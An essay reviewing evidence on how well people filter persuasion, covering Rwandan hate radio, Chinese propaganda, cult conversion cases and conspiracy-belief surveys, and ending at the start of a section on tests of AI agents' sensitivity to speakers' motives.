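Rwanda is the case people cite most often as proof that propaganda can make ordinary people kill. In 1990 a rebel army led by members of the Tutsi minority invaded Rwanda, then ruled by the Hutu majority. After the president's plane was shot down in April 1994, Hutu extremists seized power, and over the next hundred days militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. The radio station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which Hutu hardliners had founded in 1993, mixed popular music and gossip with talk that called Tutsis cockroaches. Once the killing began, it called for their extermination and sometimes told listeners where to find particular people.

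Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated the effect of the radio station RTLM by using the fact that Rwanda's hills block its signal in some places. He predicted RTLM's reception in each village and counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence there. In villages with one standard deviation more coverage, 12 to 13% more people had taken part. Coverage by another station, which did not broadcast incitement to genocide, had no such effect, so a good radio signal alone does not explain the difference.

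Militia violence was also higher where neighbouring villages had reception. The totals below combine the two effects, and subtraction gives the figures for individual violence attributed to RTLM.

| Kind of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000, of whom 16,000 through neighbouring villages | 29% |
| Individual | 432,000 | 29,000 | 7% |
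| Total | 509,000 | 51,000 | 10% |

On these estimates, about nine tenths of the participation would have happened without RTLM. But the rest still amounts to 51,000 people, which is a terrible number, and few villages had good reception. The median village had reception in only a tenth of its area.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor stand-in for listening. Most similar studies have surveys or subscription records showing that people who could receive a station did tune in, but Yanagizawa-Drott had none for Rwandan villages. Danning also found that reception did not help predict violence in villages left out of the calculation.

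Neither point shows that the effect was zero. If reception is a poor measure of listening but the errors are random, the estimated effect will usually be too small. The objection is stronger if villages with good reception differed in some other way, for instance because militias could reach them more easily. A cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence might also improve predictions only a little, because so much else varied from village to village. Still, an influence this important should leave clearer evidence, and a single study with an indirect measure of exposure can't provide much certainty.

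The court records also have problems. Yanagizawa-Drott treats the most serious legal category as militia violence, but Danning points out that it also covered officials, organisers and people accused of rape. The courts also tried people where the crime took place. If militiamen heard a name on the radio and drove to a neighbouring village without reception to find the victim, the violence would appear in the records to have spread there, even though nobody in that village had been persuaded.

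Scott Straus (2007) had already challenged the popular account of the radio station RTLM in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*. He looked at who could hear the station, when it broadcast its most extreme messages and what convicted killers said about their reasons, and he rejected the idea that it was a main cause of the genocide. According to Yanagizawa-Drott, Straus thought the broadcasts set off a limited number of attacks, spurred on some important people and reinforced what local leaders were already telling others. Convicted killers might be expected to blame the radio, so the fact that they mostly did not is some evidence for his view, although people are often wrong about what has influenced them.

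The two accounts are closer than they appear. If the radio caused a tenth of the participation, it was far from a main cause, and the large spillovers are consistent with the radio influencing a few local leaders, who then recruited others in person. In *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide* (2021), Thorsten Rogall found strong evidence of in-person recruitment. Rain on the dirt tracks to each village slowed the militias' trucks, and he used differences in rainfall to estimate that each extra militiaman who got through led about seven more civilians to take part.

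It is less clear how RTLM influenced its listeners. It may have convinced some of them that their Tutsi neighbours were plotting against them. It also made plain that the new government wanted the killing, would not punish it and would let people take their victims' property. And it may have helped listeners act together, because they knew that others were hearing the same thing. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012), an earlier version of the study, sets out this possibility in a formal model. Although the claim about a plot was false, a listener who carefully checked the message that killers would go unpunished would have had good reason to believe it, because it was true at the time.

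### Propaganda as a show of strength

Haifeng Huang (2015) builds a general theory on this idea in *Propaganda as Signaling*. Many governments produce propaganda so clumsy that hardly anyone believes it. Huang suggests that this propaganda can still help them, because only a strong state has the resources to fill schools and airwaves with it and make people sit through it. Citizens therefore learn that the government is powerful and that resisting would be dangerous.

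Huang's survey of Chinese university students found that those who knew more of what their compulsory political courses taught were no more satisfied with the government. They were, however, more likely to think it strong enough to keep control of society, and less willing to take part in dissent. This is only a correlation, and diligent students may be more cautious. His later experiment, *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), is more convincing. Crude propaganda lowered Chinese participants' opinion of their government and made them less willing to protest.

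Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new high school politics textbooks in different years. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had started high school just before and just after their province switched. Students who had used the new books viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The evidence on whether they also behaved differently was mixed.

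The design assumes that no other change reached the same students in each province at the same time. The same reform also introduced new textbooks in other subjects, so the politics books may not explain the whole effect. Some students may also have learned which answers the authorities prefer and given them to the researchers. However, the old curriculum was state propaganda too, and both groups had reason to be careful, so fear alone does not easily explain the difference in their answers. Huang's theory seems to fit slogans that nobody takes seriously better than textbooks that students study for years.

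### When the filter gave way

Mercier argues in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) that propaganda works mainly on people who already agree with it. The German radio results support this, and so does a study of Serbian radio, which is meant for Serbs but also reaches some Croatian villages. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014), DellaVigna and colleagues found that these villages gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists. If anything, the broadcasts reminded listeners of an old enemy rather than persuading them.

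The evidence contradicts the stronger claim that propaganda succeeds *only* where it fits prior opinion. German radio reduced support for the Nazis in some areas, then increased it in the same areas within weeks of a change in its message. Fox News viewers changed some of their beliefs when they watched CNN. Assuming that anyone who was persuaded must already have had some sympathy with the message would make the claim impossible to disprove. A fair test needs a measure of opinion from before the propaganda began, such as the German votes of 1890 to 1912. By that measure, sympathetic prior opinion makes propaganda much more effective but isn't necessary for it to work.

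Young audiences are the clearest exception. A seven-year-old who knows almost nothing about a subject can do little to check a claim against prior knowledge. The beliefs these children learned were false and hateful, even if Mercier could fairly say that a child who trusts a teacher is not gullible. In the German case, many people still held them half a century after the regime fell and the teaching stopped, so whatever filtering they did as adults had not removed them.

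People also filtered propaganda less well when the state monopolized information, although such monopolies usually came with fear. Hitler's speeches had little effect while rivals could answer them, whereas Nazi radio had clearer effects after the party took over the state. In Russia, a single independent channel reduced the governing party's vote share by nearly nine percentage points. But people do not always look for alternative sources. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone made almost no difference, because few students were curious enough to use it to read political news. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged students to visit foreign news sites, many kept reading them afterwards, and they could judge the news well enough that their beliefs and attitudes changed substantially.

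Propaganda can also change what people do without changing their beliefs. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) had some Rwandan communities listen to a radio soap opera about reconciliation for a year, while others listened to one about health. The reconciliation programme barely changed listeners' own beliefs about prejudice and violence, but it changed what they thought other people considered acceptable. They also became more willing to voice disagreement and to cooperate. If a hate station works the same way, a listener may reject everything it broadcasts about her neighbours and still conclude, correctly, that nobody will protect them.

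## Case studies of cults and conversion

Cults are a harder test of people's filters than broadcasts, because they may ask recruits to give up a career, their savings or a marriage. In the 1970s many parents in Britain and the United States believed that the Unification Church, led by the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon, had an almost irresistible method of conversion. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith.

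### How many people joined

The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this belief in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. The church controlled almost everything about these workshops, and guests had little chance to talk to each other without a member present, even on the way to the bathroom. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% of guests still did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The surroundings alone were therefore not enough to convert most guests. A review of the book in The Spectator (1984) reports that 4% of workshop guests were full-time members two years later.

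Many other people lost interest before attending a workshop. Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* quotes an estimate that fewer than one in 200 people who ever visited a centre were still in the movement after two years. If nearly all the lasting members had attended a workshop, there must have been more than 8,000 visitors for every 1,000 workshop guests.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
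|---|---|---|
| Visited a centre | more than 8,000 | |
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 | under 13% |
| Joined for more than a week | about 100 | 10% |
| Full-time members two years later | about 40 | 40% |

The movement therefore stayed small. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, indignant listeners rang in to say there were far more. Members were very visible because they spent long hours in busy shopping streets, and people tended to count those who joined and forget those who left.

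Whether 4% is low depends on the comparison. Hardly any of the guests would have become Unificationists without meeting the church, so the workshops persuaded about 10% of them, or 4% counting only those who stayed for two years. Few political advertisements do as well, even though voting is a much smaller commitment than the church asked for, which included fundraising in the street all day and marrying someone Moon had chosen. But the guests had volunteered for the workshop, so they were presumably much more open to the message than most people.

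Not everyone who left had rejected the message. Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, tested 104 people at similar workshops in the United States. After the first two days, 71% left, and they had accepted less of the church's teaching than those who stayed. In the end 9% joined. The other 20% stayed longer but did not join, although they believed as much of the teaching as the joiners did and felt as close to the group. The joiners had weaker ties to people outside. Only about nine people joined, so this comparison is rather shaky. But it suggests that some guests went home because of their outside ties. If so, counting refusals overstates how well people filter persuasion.

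### Friends before beliefs

John Lofland and Rodney Stark had noticed the importance of personal ties much earlier, when they observed the church's first small American group in the early 1960s. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) describe converts who grew attached to a member while they still found the doctrine doubtful or even absurd. They write that conversion was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The group's missionary, whom they call Miss Lee, first won over a housewife named Bertha. Bertha's friends Minnie Mae and Alice followed, as did Alice's husband and his workmate. A graduate student, Lester, turned his life over to Miss Lee weeks before he could reconcile her teaching with his own thinking.

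Personal ties could also lead people to leave. One newly married student had begun to accept the doctrine, but his wife was uncomfortable at the meetings. He rushed in one night and tearfully announced that he was leaving. He still thought the message was probably true, and took months to stop believing it.

We would expect this pattern if people judge a message partly by its source's benevolence and competence. A friend easily passes the test of benevolence, and here deserves to, because most recruiters sincerely think they are saving the recruit. Members sometimes posed as fellow seekers at other groups' meetings, but they believed the doctrine, so being good at catching liars would have given a recruit little protection. Friendship is much poorer evidence of competence. A kind person may know nothing about when the world will end, and the recruit has no way to check.

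Beliefs mattered too, since the doctrine fitted the views of Lofland and Stark's converts, who already thought that spirits intervene in the world and that every life has a purpose. The full model has seven conditions, including long-standing frustration, a religious search and a turning point such as failing at college. All 15 converts with complete records met all seven, but Lofland and Stark had built the model from the same people. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) studied American recruits to a Buddhist movement and found little support for the model as a whole. Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies and concluded that only bonds and intensive contact with members seemed indispensable.

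### Brainwashing and the cost of leaving

The brainwashing thesis treats conversion as something a group does to a victim. In 1961 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton published a study of people who had been through "thought reform" in Communist China. He described methods such as controlling all communication and demanding constant confession. The psychologist Margaret Singer and others later applied similar ideas to new religions. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, notes that supporters of the thesis traced the techniques to the Russian purge trials of the 1930s and to China's treatment of prisoners of war. Unlike prisoners, people at the London workshops could leave, and most of them did.

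*Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986), a review of the research, adds that supporters of the thesis had rarely studied current members. They relied mainly on former members, especially those whom deprogrammers had removed. People who left on their own tended to be much less condemning. But current members are also unreliable witnesses. Robert Balch, who joined a UFO cult undercover, found that its leaders expected every member to act like a believer, so outward enthusiasm was weak evidence of private conviction. The cult later took the name Heaven's Gate, and 39 of its members killed themselves in 1997.

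Barker's figures are strong evidence against irresistible recruitment, but they are less informative about the minority who stay. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who defended the idea of brainwashing in the 1990s, applied it mainly to retention. He argued that people may join freely and then come to feel, because of the group's influence, that they would lose far too much by leaving. This is more plausible than the older idea of irresistible recruitment, but it can't be true of every cult to the same degree. The Unification Church lost about 60% of joiners within two years, and a large majority of the first children to grow up in it have since left.

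Other groups had a stronger hold on their members. Barker, in *In God's Name*, describes a woman she calls Amy, who went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. Amy had answered an advertisement for yoga classes. The movement behind them also ran schools for orphans, and its mixture of spirituality and good works matched what she already believed. She took more classes, moved in with the group, and eventually went to a training centre in a remote part of South America. By then the movement had detached her from her family and former friends. It also discouraged close friendships between members by sending the friends to different parts of the world. When she raised doubts, leaders told her to stop intellectualising and surrender more completely. At the centre she fasted, slept little and suffered sexual abuse, which the group presented as a lesson in detachment.

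Isolation removes the people who might have objected. When members hide their doubts, they also leave each other feeling alone in having them, and Asch's experiments suggest that even one ally makes it much easier to resist a group. The demands on Amy also grew in small steps. If she compared each one with what she had already accepted, none may have seemed outrageous, though she would presumably have dismissed a yoga teacher who proposed a hijacking in the first lesson. After several years, leaving would have meant losing her home and her purpose and admitting that she had suffered for nothing, which gave her a strong motive not to examine the evidence closely. However, Amy told Barker most of this long afterwards, and people's accounts of their conversions tend to become more selective with time.

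### Jonestown and Aum Shinrikyo

The Peoples Temple was an American church whose leader, Jim Jones, moved many of his followers to a settlement in the Guyanese jungle. In November 1978 US Congressman Leo Ryan visited to investigate, and attackers killed him and four companions at a nearby airstrip. Within hours Jones and more than 900 followers were dead, most of them from cyanide. They had rehearsed the suicide several times, so the order was already familiar to them.

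Jones persuaded only some of the 900 people who died. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and adults killed the babies first, using syringes to squirt poison into their mouths. Barker reports that several people died of gunshot wounds as they tried to escape. One woman, Christine Miller, argued at the final meeting that they should live, and a tape recording captured the crowd shouting her down. Some of the adults surely believed in what they were doing. Others may have seen no way to get past the armed guards and through miles of jungle, or no reason to go on once their children were dead. We can't tell how many belonged to each group.

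In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement that grew out of a yoga school, released the nerve gas sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Aum had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan, a tiny share of the population, and only five men carried the gas onto the trains. According to Barker, the vast majority of ordinary members did not know that their leaders were planning an attack.

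Joining Aum was therefore very different from accepting mass murder. Barker distinguishes the leader who sets a goal, the deputies who turn it into a plan, the foot soldiers who carry it out, and the followers who know little about it. Most of Aum's members never had the chance to accept or reject the plan. The leaders may have kept it secret because they expected many members to refuse, but they also had to hide it from the police. The five attackers are more troubling cases because they included a heart surgeon and trained physicists, whose education did not protect them and made them more useful to the group.

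### *When Prophecy Fails*

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, was for decades the best-known evidence that cult members cling to refuted beliefs. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The researchers and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. When neither flood nor saucers came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began seeking converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people might relieve by persuading others to agree with them.

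*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines from the period to show that this story is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, published the prophecy in a magazine in September 1954, and the researchers' own notes describe a "vigorous attempt" to convert visiting teenagers before the predicted date. The group broke up soon after the flood failed to come. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. In the 24 volumes of her later teachings, she never defends the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

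The researchers also helped cause the events they reported. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked her first attempt to explain the failure, went outside, and begged Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the world being spared only after that. Another observer invented a prophetic dream and faked messages from space.

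Parts of the original account still hold. Members did accept the new explanation for at least a few days. Laughead vividly described what he stood to lose by leaving, even though Riecken had prompted him. Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in messages from aliens for years. Kelly doesn't count this as belief surviving disproof, because such ideas were common among UFO enthusiasts and did not depend on the prophecy. It is still relevant to filtering, because they seem to have given up only the claim that a date could refute. Kelly's evidence about what the Laugheads privately thought is weaker, since he relies mainly on their later silence about the prophecy to infer that they gave it up. His findings also don't affect the many laboratory experiments on cognitive dissonance.

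Later studies mostly contradicted Festinger's claim that believers seek more converts after a prophecy fails. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not begin seeking converts after the disaster it predicted did not happen, and a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Researchers also found that failed predictions reduced recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses.

### Cases chosen because they succeeded

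Kelly argues that scholars have overestimated how often religious groups survive a failed prophecy, because surviving groups are easier to find and study. An influential 1985 review cited five groups that survived. According to Kelly, two had collapsed immediately, one had shrunk badly, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth.

Evidence about gullibility is also skewed towards extreme cases. Barker thought in 1986 that more than 1,000 cults might have been founded since the Second World War, and that many had never had even 100 followers at one time. People write books about the ones that grew large or killed someone. Jonestown and Aum therefore show that people's filters can fail disastrously, but not how often they do. Barker could calculate how often people joined in her London study because she counted everyone who came to the workshops, including those who didn't join.

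Famous cases are also a poor guide to causes. Monasteries isolate their members and demand obedience and celibacy, but they very rarely end in mass suicide. Barker complained that few studies of new religions used a comparison group, so readers couldn't tell whether a feature was found only in cults. Before 1978, anti-cult campaigners had not listed the People's Temple among the groups they warned about.

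A low conversion rate is only partly reassuring, because the harm also depends on what each convert does. Suppose a seller of useless pills reaches a million people and persuades 1% of them to spend $50 each. Those 10,000 customers lose $500,000 in total. Now suppose a violent movement reaches the same million people and converts ten. This time 99.999% of the audience resisted, but ten people who trust each other and share a goal can do things that 10,000 separate customers never would. For example, Aum's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway needed only five members to carry the gas.

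## Surveys of conspiracy belief

Surveys avoid the bias towards famous cases because they question a cross-section of the public, including people no movement ever won over. Researchers define a conspiracy theory as an explanation that, without good public evidence, blames events on a few powerful people working secretly for their own benefit. The survey results look alarming because, if the polls are right, some of these theories have tens of millions of believers.

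### How many people believe, and whether the number has grown

In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) asked new samples the same questions, word for word, that older American polls had used.

| Claim | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person was involved in killing President Kennedy | 50% (1966) | 56% (2021) |
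| The government is hiding proof of UFOs or alien visits | 49% (1996) | 50% (2021) |
| A larger conspiracy killed Martin Luther King | 59% (1981) | 33% (2021) |
| Reagan's campaign got Iran to hold American hostages until after the 1980 election | 43% (1991) | 12% (2021) |
| US officials planned the September 11 attacks | 19% (2011) | 19% (2021) |
| The government faked the moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% (2021) |
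| The government wants people to use fluorescent bulbs because they make people obedient | 11% (2011) | 12% (2021) |

Across 46 conspiracy claims, belief rose for seven, fell for 17 and did not clearly change for 22. The pattern was similar in six European countries between 2016 and 2018, where belief rose in one of 35 comparisons and fell in seven.

Pollsters tend to ask about a theory while it is in the news, so belief in it would probably fall later even if people remained just as ready to believe new ones. But newer theories did not start out with more support than older ones, and Americans' general tendency to suspect conspiracies stayed level from 2012 to 2021. Social media therefore does not seem to have made people much more conspiratorial, at least up to 2021, contrary to the common view.

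Individual theories gain and lose believers. Gallup found that 52% of Americans suspected a conspiracy just after Kennedy's murder in 1963 and 65% did in 2023. The figure reached 81% in between, according to Carlson's *Most Americans Believe Oswald Conspired With Others to Kill JFK*. QAnon, whose followers believe that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of child traffickers, may have grown slightly. In *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021*, the polling institute PRRI put agreement with the movement's main tenets at 14% in March 2021 and 18% a year later.

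The newest theories have no earlier figures for comparison. After a gunman attacked the White House Correspondents' Dinner in April 2026, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 24% thought the attack was fake, 45% thought it was real and 32% were unsure. OPB's *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure* (2026) reports that 30% thought at least one of three incidents, this attack and two earlier attempts on Trump's life, was staged.

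### What the answers mean

Researchers made up a conspiracy theory about light bulbs for a survey, so nobody had spread it beforehand. More than a tenth of Americans still agreed with it. Some may have found it plausible when they were asked, but others were probably not expressing a belief.

Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* re-examines experiments in which some people saw a statement and others saw its opposite. For example, 24% agreed that ordinary people sometimes have to use a little violence to get votes counted properly, but only 12% disagreed with the opposite statement. If the tendency to agree raises the first figure as much as it lowers the second, the true figure is halfway between them, at 18%.

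The size of this bias depends on who answers the survey. In an August 2025 repeat of the experiment, the gap between the two wordings averaged about 12 percentage points on one commercial panel and 5 on a panel with more careful respondents. Oddly, people on the first panel who said they had postgraduate degrees were the most inclined to agree, a pattern that did not appear on the second. The likely explanation is "survey trolls", people who click through the questions or lie, including about their education. Questions designed to catch inattentive people did not remove the problem.

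The NewsGuard poll also used one-sided statements, each claiming that an attack "was staged". If the gap was as large as on the worse panel, we should subtract half of it, or 6 points. About 18% would still have thought the April attack was fake, so agreement bias makes the figure less certain but probably doesn't explain most of it.

Some of the rest may be partisan cheering. York (2026) notes in *Dems living in fantasy world* that more than 40% of Democrats called some of the attacks staged. A Democrat who has never thought much about the shooting might say this to express dislike of Trump. Paying for accuracy can reduce such answers. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) found in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, greatly narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on political facts. But payment did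 not eliminate the tendency to agree with statements.

A "not sure" option lets people say they have no opinion, and about a third of respondents chose it in the NewsGuard poll. It doesn't fix agreement bias, since on the better panel the wording mattered more when people had this option. It also lets journalists choose their headline, depending on how they count unsure respondents. The Miami Herald's *Americans Are Skeptical of Donald Trump Assassination Attempts* reported that a majority doubted the attacks, but that figure included everyone who was unsure.

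Questions that measure certainty give much less alarming results. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, asked 2,480 American adults about four false vaccine claims. For each claim, fewer than one in ten said it was "definitely true", while at least half said it was "probably true" or "probably false". Only 1% believed all four claims and were certain of at least three.

Measured support for QAnon also depends on the question. In PRRI's *The Persistence of QAnon in the Post-Trump Era* (2022), 16% of respondents agreed that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control the government, media and finance, but 5% agreed completely. When Uscinski and colleagues asked people whether they were believers in QAnon, 5% to 6% said yes.

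*How Americans Decide What's Real*, a summer 2026 survey by Echelon Insights and Foretell, found that 48% of adults agreed that the official version of major events is usually a cover story (19% strongly and 29% somewhat). The survey sorted people into groups by their answers, and almost everyone in two of the groups agreed with this statement. One of these groups distrusted nearly every source, but the other trusted nearly every source, including the federal government, despite believing that official versions are usually cover stories. People in the second group may be gullible and accept almost anything they hear, or they may just agree with almost anything in a survey.

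Some errors make the figures too low. People may hide beliefs that others would mock, and those most suspicious of authority may refuse to answer surveys. We don't know how far these errors offset the ones that make the figures too high. Most of the errors distort trends less than levels, as long as the question stays the same. However, Uscinski and colleagues switched from telephone interviews to online panels for many questions, and trolls on those panels would tend to inflate the later figures. The small rise in moon-landing denial is therefore doubtful, while the lack of a general rise is more convincing.

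### Pizzagate and beliefs that people don't act on

In 2016 a theory spread online that allies of Hillary Clinton were abusing children at Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington. Politics and Rights Review's *Why People Believe Conspiracy Theories Despite the Evidence* (2026) recounts that Edgar Maddison Welch went there with an AR-15 rifle on 4 December. He found no captive children and surrendered to the police.

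Mercier uses Pizzagate to argue that most believers held the theory only reflectively, meaning that it had little effect on what they did. Many people professed it, but only Welch turned up armed to free the children he believed were held in the restaurant. Others left one-star reviews, which is not how people would normally respond if they thought children were being abused there. The same argument applies to the wider theory that elites in government and Hollywood were running a massive child sex trafficking racket. In 2021, 34% of Americans agreed with it, which would be more than 80 million adults, but very few of them seem to have done anything about it.

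But an armed rescue is too demanding a test of belief. Most people who were certain that a neighbour was abusing a child would not break in with a rifle either. They would call the police, and if they thought the police were part of the plot, they might do nothing out of fear. A fairer test is whether believers take easy, safe actions, such as avoiding the restaurant or changing their vote. Some believers sent threats to the restaurant's owner and staff, which was nastier but carried little risk. Similarly, people who thought the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax harassed the parents of murdered children.

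### Beliefs that may guide action

Refusing a vaccine is a better test because it is easy and can have serious consequences. KFF compared parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines for their children with parents who had kept their children up to date.

| Claim called definitely or probably true | Skipped or delayed | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism | 57% | 30% |
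| Covid vaccines have killed more people than the virus | 55% | 29% |
| mRNA vaccines can alter DNA | 52% | 23% |
| Measles vaccines are more dangerous than measles | 43% | 18% |

These differences remain after allowing for age, education and party, but they don't show whether the belief or the behavior came first. A parent who skipped a vaccine because her child hates needles, or because she distrusts doctors, may later adopt the claim that vaccines cause autism to justify her decision. Even then, the claim could do harm by making her less likely to change her mind.

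Parents can refuse a vaccine without being convinced that it is harmful. Nearly half of those who had skipped or delayed vaccines gave mixed answers across the four claims and were often unsure. If a mother thinks there is even a 10% chance that a vaccine causes autism, and that her child is unlikely to catch measles, she may well refuse it. A persuader who wants people to do nothing therefore has an easier job, because they only need to create doubt. By late June 2026 the United States had recorded 2,134 measles cases that year, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025, according to CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* (2026).

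This may also help with a puzzle in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Beliefs* by the psychologist van Prooijen (2026). He accepts that conspiracy belief has not risen, but struggles to reconcile this with falling vaccination. Vaccination could fall without more people believing a conspiracy theory if more people became unsure, or if those who already had doubts became more willing to act on them.

The evidence on political violence is harder to interpret. Enders, Klofstad and Uscinski (2024) found that people who believe conspiracy theories are more likely to support violence, but the link is weaker for popular theories and changes over time. The weaker link for popular theories fits Mercier's view fairly well, since a theory that half the country accepts must have many casual believers. But survey trolls would produce the same pattern. If 3% of respondents agree with every statement, including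 those supporting violence, they make up 6% of the apparent believers in a theory that half the sample endorses and 30% of those in a theory that 10% endorse.

We can learn more about cause from individual attacks. Welch had no evident reason to choose that pizzeria except the theory, so his belief in it almost certainly determined his target. It is much less clear whether he would otherwise have used a gun somewhere else.

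### People who go looking for the claim

Many researchers think conspiracy theories spread mainly because people want them. A person who already hates a politician looks for accusations against him, finds one and passes it on to others who feel the same. On this account, whoever made up the story didn't have to persuade anyone.

According to KFF's *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think*, surges of online interest in a health myth probably come from a fairly small group of existing believers talking to one another. Trust in sources follows party loyalty. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Some of this shift may be sensible, since new leaders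 can make an agency more or less reliable, but the two parties can't both be right about whether reliability rose or fell.

Adam Enders, in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes another source of demand for conspiracy theories besides party, a general suspicion of the political establishment that is separate from left and right. But this suspicion may not be what links conspiracy beliefs to one another. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research challenges a popular explanation for why conspiracy theories cluster* that a study of nearly 30,000 people in 17 country samples found that a general conspiracy mindset is rarely central to their beliefs.

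The evidence that personal unhappiness creates demand for conspiracy theories is weaker. Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, followed 55,269 New Zealanders over four annual surveys. When people felt less in control of their lives than usual, their conspiracy belief later rose only slightly. Adamus, Šrol and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations*, surveyed 925 people three times and found that money worries followed conspiracy belief rather than preceding it. Lonely people believe more conspiracy theories, but *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?* found no sign that either leads to the other over time. Unhappy people may be more drawn to these theories, but changes in their circumstances seem to explain little of what they come to believe.

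Demand can't be the whole explanation, because arguments from Costello's AI models moved belief in both directions. Dolan (2026), in *People who believe conspiracy theories overestimate how many others agree*, describes research suggesting that believers' mistaken sense of consensus may also help the theories spread.

If the demand account is mostly right, many believers are not gullible. Gullibility requires trusting others too readily, and someone who repeats a rumour because it makes their side look good may hardly care who started it. But they are still wrong, and if they act on the rumour, they can do as much harm as someone who was fooled.

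A filter that favours welcome claims is also easy to exploit. Suppose people accept 60% of the false claims that suit their side and 10% of those that don't. A liar who tells one side's preferred story to equal numbers on both sides convinces 35% of them, but he convinces 60% if he writes a version to suit each side. He can't easily turn people against their own side this way, but he can direct a vague grievance at a particular target. Many Americans distrusted Clinton in 2016, for example, and the Pizzagate conspiracy theory directed some of that distrust at a pizzeria.

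### What surveys can show about persuasion

A survey taken at one time, like the Hungarian poll, can't measure a persuasion rate because it has no comparison group that never encountered the claim. KFF found that 37% of adults who get health information from social media at least weekly accept the autism claim or lean towards it, compared with 16% of those who never do. Social media may have persuaded some of them, but people who distrust doctors may also be more likely to look for health information there.

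Repeated polls show that wider exposure to a claim doesn't guarantee belief in it. The share of Americans who had heard that measles vaccines are more dangerous than measles rose between 2024 and 2025, yet the share who called the claim definitely false also rose, from 38% in March 2024 to 44% in 2026. But people's resistance to a particular claim can weaken. The share who called the claim about deaths from Covid vaccines definitely false fell from 47% in 2023 to 39% in 2026.

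A stable share of believers can also hide a lot of persuasion. If 20% of people believe a theory in both years, they may be the same people, or a quarter of the original believers may have given it up while an equal number of others adopted it. Only a survey that returns to the same people can distinguish these cases, and finding out whether persuasion caused the changes also requires an experiment that varies what people hear. Repetition makes claims seem truer in laboratory experiments, but *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* leaves open whether that effect lasts for conspiracy theories.

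## Tests of single AI agents as recipients of persuasion

AI agents are easier to study than survey respondents because researchers can run the same agent on the same task with and without a message and compare its behavior.

### Allowing for a speaker's motives

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models discount what someone says when that person has something to gain. In one experiment, two players estimated how many more blue than yellow circles a picture contained. The player with the harder pictures then either received an estimate from the other player as advice or secretly saw the other player's real answer. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates less towards the advice than towards the secretly seen answer. They also moved them less when the players were competing.

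A second experiment used recommendations in finance, property and medicine. The speaker might be a stranger or a close friend, and might earn anything from nothing to $1,000 for making the recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the models' reactions with those of an ideal listener, who assumes that the speaker is pursuing a mixture of two gains:

speaker's aim = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's own gain

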